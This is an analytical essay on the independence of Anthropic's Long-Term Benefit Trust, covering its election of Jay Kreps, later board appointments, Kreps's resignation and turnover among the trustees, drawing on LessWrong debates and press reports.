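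Nearly all the recorded opinion about Kreps comes from LessWrong, and there is little of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had 206 points and 21 comments by March 2026, but only about half a dozen of the comments were about the appointment. LessWrong's readers worry about AI catastrophe far more than most people do, so it isn't surprising that they wanted a safety specialist. Anthropic's investors and business customers may well have preferred someone like Kreps, but they left no public record of their views.

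## Did the Trust act independently of investors and management?

The trustees elected Kreps, and neither Anthropic's managers nor its investors had a vote. It isn't public whether the trustees found him themselves or approved someone the company had suggested. The choice was therefore independent in the formal sense, and the evidence about practical independence is thin. Four things would help to settle it:

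- who cast the votes, and who had put those people on the Trust
- who proposed the candidate
- whether he had ties to Anthropic or its investors, or pay that depended on the share price
- whether the Trust, or any director it elected, has ever opposed management

### Who voted for Kreps

When Anthropic announced the appointment, only three of the five trustees remained: Shah, Bahl and Robinson. Matheny and Christiano had left, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that week that Christiano's seat was still empty. So those three probably made the decision, although Anthropic hasn't given the date of the vote.

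Anthropic's executives had picked all three remaining trustees. According to TIME, they chose the original trustees for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Christiano had been the obvious choice for AI safety and Matheny for national security, so after they left, the trustees' expertise was mainly in social enterprise.

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. It could easily do both. Trustees can still oppose the founders who helped select them. But founders who care about the mission will look for people who share their view of it, and those people may be slow to suspect the founders of abandoning it.

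Shah also had a loose social connection to Anthropic's management. Lichtenberg notes that Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, co-founded it. This is weak evidence about how Shah would vote, but it suggests that Anthropic found at least some of its trustees among people with ties to its leaders.

The ban on trustees owning Anthropic shares does more to keep them independent of investors than of management. Investors can influence trustees mostly through money, while managers can also influence them through friendship, shared beliefs and control over what they hear about the company.

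### Who proposed him, and what did he stand to gain?

Anthropic hasn't said who first suggested Kreps. The trustees had full-time jobs running other organisations and would have found it hard to find and vet a software executive without the company's help. Daniela Amodei, who vouched for him in the announcement, had probably met him beforehand, which would be normal for a company's president.

The LessWrong critic who complained about late appointments later described a much stricter procedure, in which the trustees would tell the board and management nothing until they had decided. The critic thought this would have serious drawbacks and wasn't sure whether to recommend it. There is no sign that the trustees tried anything like it when they appointed Kreps.

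Kreps himself looks fairly independent. Nobody seems to have reported that he had worked for Anthropic, invested in it, had family there or represented one of its investors. By contrast, the other three directors were two founders and an investor. Kreps already ran a listed company, so he didn't need a director's fee or the prestige of the seat. But a sitting chief executive has little time to study another company's AI models.

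Kreps's pay is harder to judge. Trustees can't hold Anthropic stock, but Anthropic's public explanation of the Trust doesn't extend that ban to the directors they elect. Anthropic didn't mention pay when it announced Kreps. A company that lists its shares normally has to report what each director earned in its last full financial year, which would cover 2025 but not necessarily what Anthropic offered him in 2024. Stock would have given him a personal reason to care about Anthropic's valuation, but that would matter more for his later votes than for whether the trustees chose him freely.

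### Do directors elected by the Trust have different incentives?

Even if the trustees chose Kreps entirely by themselves, he might have behaved like any other director once he joined. Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, had told TIME that directors elected by the Trust also owe fiduciary obligations to stockholders. TIME inferred that they probably couldn't do anything as drastic as firing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board had done. It concluded that the Trust had limited influence because its directors would "in practice face similar incentives to the rest of the board".

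An Anthropic employee, probably Hatfield-Dodds, later objected on LessWrong that this confuses duties with incentives. All directors have the same legal duties, but a director elected by the Trust is likely to own a very different amount of stock from the chief executive. Kreps also depended on the Trust, not stockholders, to keep his seat.

Owing duties to stockholders also doesn't stop directors from firing a chief executive, since directors of ordinary companies owe those duties and still do it. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase stockholders' profits when they fired Sam Altman, yet he was back within five days because Microsoft, other investors and the staff pushed for his return. Anthropic's investors and staff could do the same whatever the directors' legal duties. TIME may therefore have been right to doubt that the Trust's directors would remove Dario Amodei, but this kind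 of pressure is a better reason for doubt than the directors' duties to stockholders.

The LessWrong critic agreed that the article underrated the Trust's legal power, and suspected that Anthropic had sought out the article to reassure investors. There is no proof of that. But Israel told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with presenting the Trust to the public as a serious check. The critic argued that an institution is weaker if people believe it can't act.

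Investors can also influence a board without voting. In TIME's article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute asked what would happen if Anthropic ran short of money and had to choose between collapse and a large technology company's terms. Directors elected by the Trust would face that choice too. The public offering made that choice less urgent, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale, according to Zinner. But it had also committed to spend roughly $900 billion over the long term, nearly all of it on computing. Several of its suppliers bought non-voting shares and have separate contracts covering financing and unpaid rent. Zinner points out that these contracts aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

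### Formal power and practical influence

The fullest public argument about the Trust's influence took place between the same critic and the same employee, around autumn 2025. The critic said that the Trust provided no meaningful oversight and that Anthropic's leaders had strong control over board appointments.

The employee called the second claim simply false. Managers might have influence if the trustees trusted their advice, the employee said, but the Trust had the legal right to appoint a majority of the board, and taking that right away without its consent would be extremely difficult. The employee added that, besides electing directors, the trustees were consulted on changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing more capable models. They also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it. The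 employee considered this meaningful oversight by a body meant to be a backstop, with no part in daily management.

The critic accepted all of the formal points. By "strong control" they had meant that managers' influence over appointments was comparable to what the Trust exerted in practice. They were not reassured by the appointments because the directors lacked relevant expertise and weren't working on Anthropic full-time. They mostly blamed the trustees, who they thought should have made governing Anthropic their main job. The critic still thought Anthropic was the best-governed company trying to build human-level AI, but credited its executives rather than the Trust.

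Several of the critic's proposed remedies would make the trustees less dependent on management for information. The Trust could hire its own full-time staff. It could also employ someone on Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended. That person would report to the trustees and own no stock, and Anthropic couldn't dismiss them. The critic also thought Dario Amodei's power came largely from staff loyalty, which no share class can take away. The critic proposed that he tell employees that he wouldn't manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the Trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees shouldn't either.

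Both sides have a point, but they used different evidence. The employee could see some of what happened inside the company, and the safety reports the trustees received are the most specific evidence that they did anything beyond choosing directors. But receiving a report is very different from delaying a model because of it, and the employee gave no example of the trustees changing a decision. The critic had only public information, which would look much the same whether the trustees were passive or often argued with management in private.

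No public record seems to show the Trust, Kreps or any other Trust-elected director opposing Anthropic's management. One might have expected a sign of opposition when Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at least one LessWrong reader thought violated the policy's spirit. By the employee's account, Anthropic would have consulted the trustees about the new version, but it isn't known whether they objected.

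It may be unclear when their directors should step in. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

### The directors who followed

Appointments are the one kind of decision by the trustees that outsiders can see, so the later ones are useful evidence about the first.

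| Director | Joined | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Chief executive of Confluent | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | 2025 | Co-founder and former chief executive of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official in President Trump's first term | Probably the Trust, but disputed |
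| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Physician and chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | The Trust |

All four had held senior jobs at large companies, and none was a specialist in AI safety. The stated reasons later moved somewhat closer to the Trust's purpose. According to Anthropic, Shah cited Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". For Narasimhan, Anthropic stressed the development of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and Shah praised a career spent "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". Drug companies must test products for harm before selling them, so this experience is more relevant to Anthropic's mission than experience with enterprise customers.

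The pattern of appointments would look the same whether the trustees think a board needs experienced executives whom management will listen to, or simply accept the kind of person management would have chosen anyway. Daniela Amodei publicly praised Kreps, Liddell and Narasimhan, but this is weak evidence because companies almost always praise new directors when announcing them. Electing a director who had publicly criticised Anthropic would have been much better evidence of independence, and the Trust has not done so.

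Anthropic said that Narasimhan's arrival gave directors appointed by the Trust a majority. The board had seven members, so the Trust must have appointed four, but Anthropic had announced only three as Trust appointees. loops concluded by elimination that Liddell was the fourth. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who writes about AI companies, thought so too at first, but then accepted Stein-Perlman's suggestion that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

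It is unclear whether the fourth director in the Trust's announced majority was Liddell or Daniela Amodei. Vox had reported in 2023 that the Trust would eventually take over Daniela Amodei's seat. Anthropic had also said that the Trust appointed Kreps and Hastings, but its announcement of Liddell mentioned the Trust only as one of the bodies that elect the board. However, loops had read the September 2026 certificate and treated both Amodeis as directors elected by common stockholders. If the fourth was Liddell, the Trust had put four outsiders on the board. If it was Daniela Amodei, the majority included Anthropic's own president, and outsiders chosen by the Trust had only three of the seven seats.

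In the autumn of 2025 the board had five members, and the Trust had chosen two of the three it was entitled to choose. Every seat was full, so a third new director would have had to replace someone, and Vox's report suggests that this would have been Daniela Amodei. According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. Enlarging the board let the Trust add directors without making a founder leave. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have given that as the reason, but the trustees avoided what would have been the clearest test of their independence so far.

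### Kreps's resignation and the empty seat

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, 38 days after Anthropic announced the majority. He shared the news in a LinkedIn post, which loops links to, writing that he had stepped down after "two exciting years". Someone leaving in protest wouldn't usually write that. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest but offered no evidence.

His departure left six directors. Kingston counted three from the Trust and three from stockholders, so the Trust no longer had a majority of the sitting directors. If the two groups had split over a model launch, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter with his tie-breaking vote. A conflict of interest would presumably have stopped him from using it in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion normally fails, so he would have kept his job anyway. Directors rarely split according to who appointed them, and there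 is no evidence that this board ever did.

The Trust could have restored its majority by electing someone. It still hadn't done so by 7 October, when loops wrote that it "should really get on filling that vacant seat", and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a replacement since. The trustees may have been looking for someone without conflicts, which is hard because Anthropic does business with so much of the technology industry. They may also have trusted the remaining directors enough not to hurry. Either way, they let more than four months pass without a majority while Anthropic prepared for its stock-market listing and rewrote its voting rules.

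### The trustees after Kreps's appointment

Most of the people who run the Trust have changed since it elected Kreps.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Development charity | 2023 to about January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisation | 2023 to about January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | National security and policy research | Until December 2023 |
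| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | Until April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former California Supreme Court justice | From January 2026, reportedly until August |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US Federal Reserve | Since June or July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 |

Of the five trustees Anthropic's executives picked, only Shah remains. Sitting trustees elected the other three current members, and one seat is empty. Before electing anyone, trustees have to consult the company and, according to Zinner, notify the board's nominating committee, so management still has a say. But the worry that executives hand-picked the whole Trust applies much more strongly to the election of Kreps than to the Trust's decisions now.

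The newer trustees also have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic. Anthropic introduced Fontaine as a former official at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Either could resign in public protest, and management would have to take that threat seriously. Still, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, noted that critics continued to question the Trust's structure as Bernanke joined.

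Cuéllar's case is more troubling. He reportedly left the Trust in August 2026 to become an executive at Anthropic. He was one of apparently only three trustees when the Trust elected Narasimhan, four months before the reported move. The move doesn't show that he had the job in mind while he was a trustee, but a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can hope for a well-paid job at the company. A waiting period between the two roles would address this, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced one.

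The Trust still hasn't replaced Christiano with another technical AI safety specialist. Kingston, writing before Chris Stubbs joined, thought the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of people losing control of AI. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, so his background is closer to the technical expertise the critics wanted. Even so, Mowshowitz wrote a week later that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without technical expertise in AI safety can hire advisers, but until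 they do, they will depend largely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.
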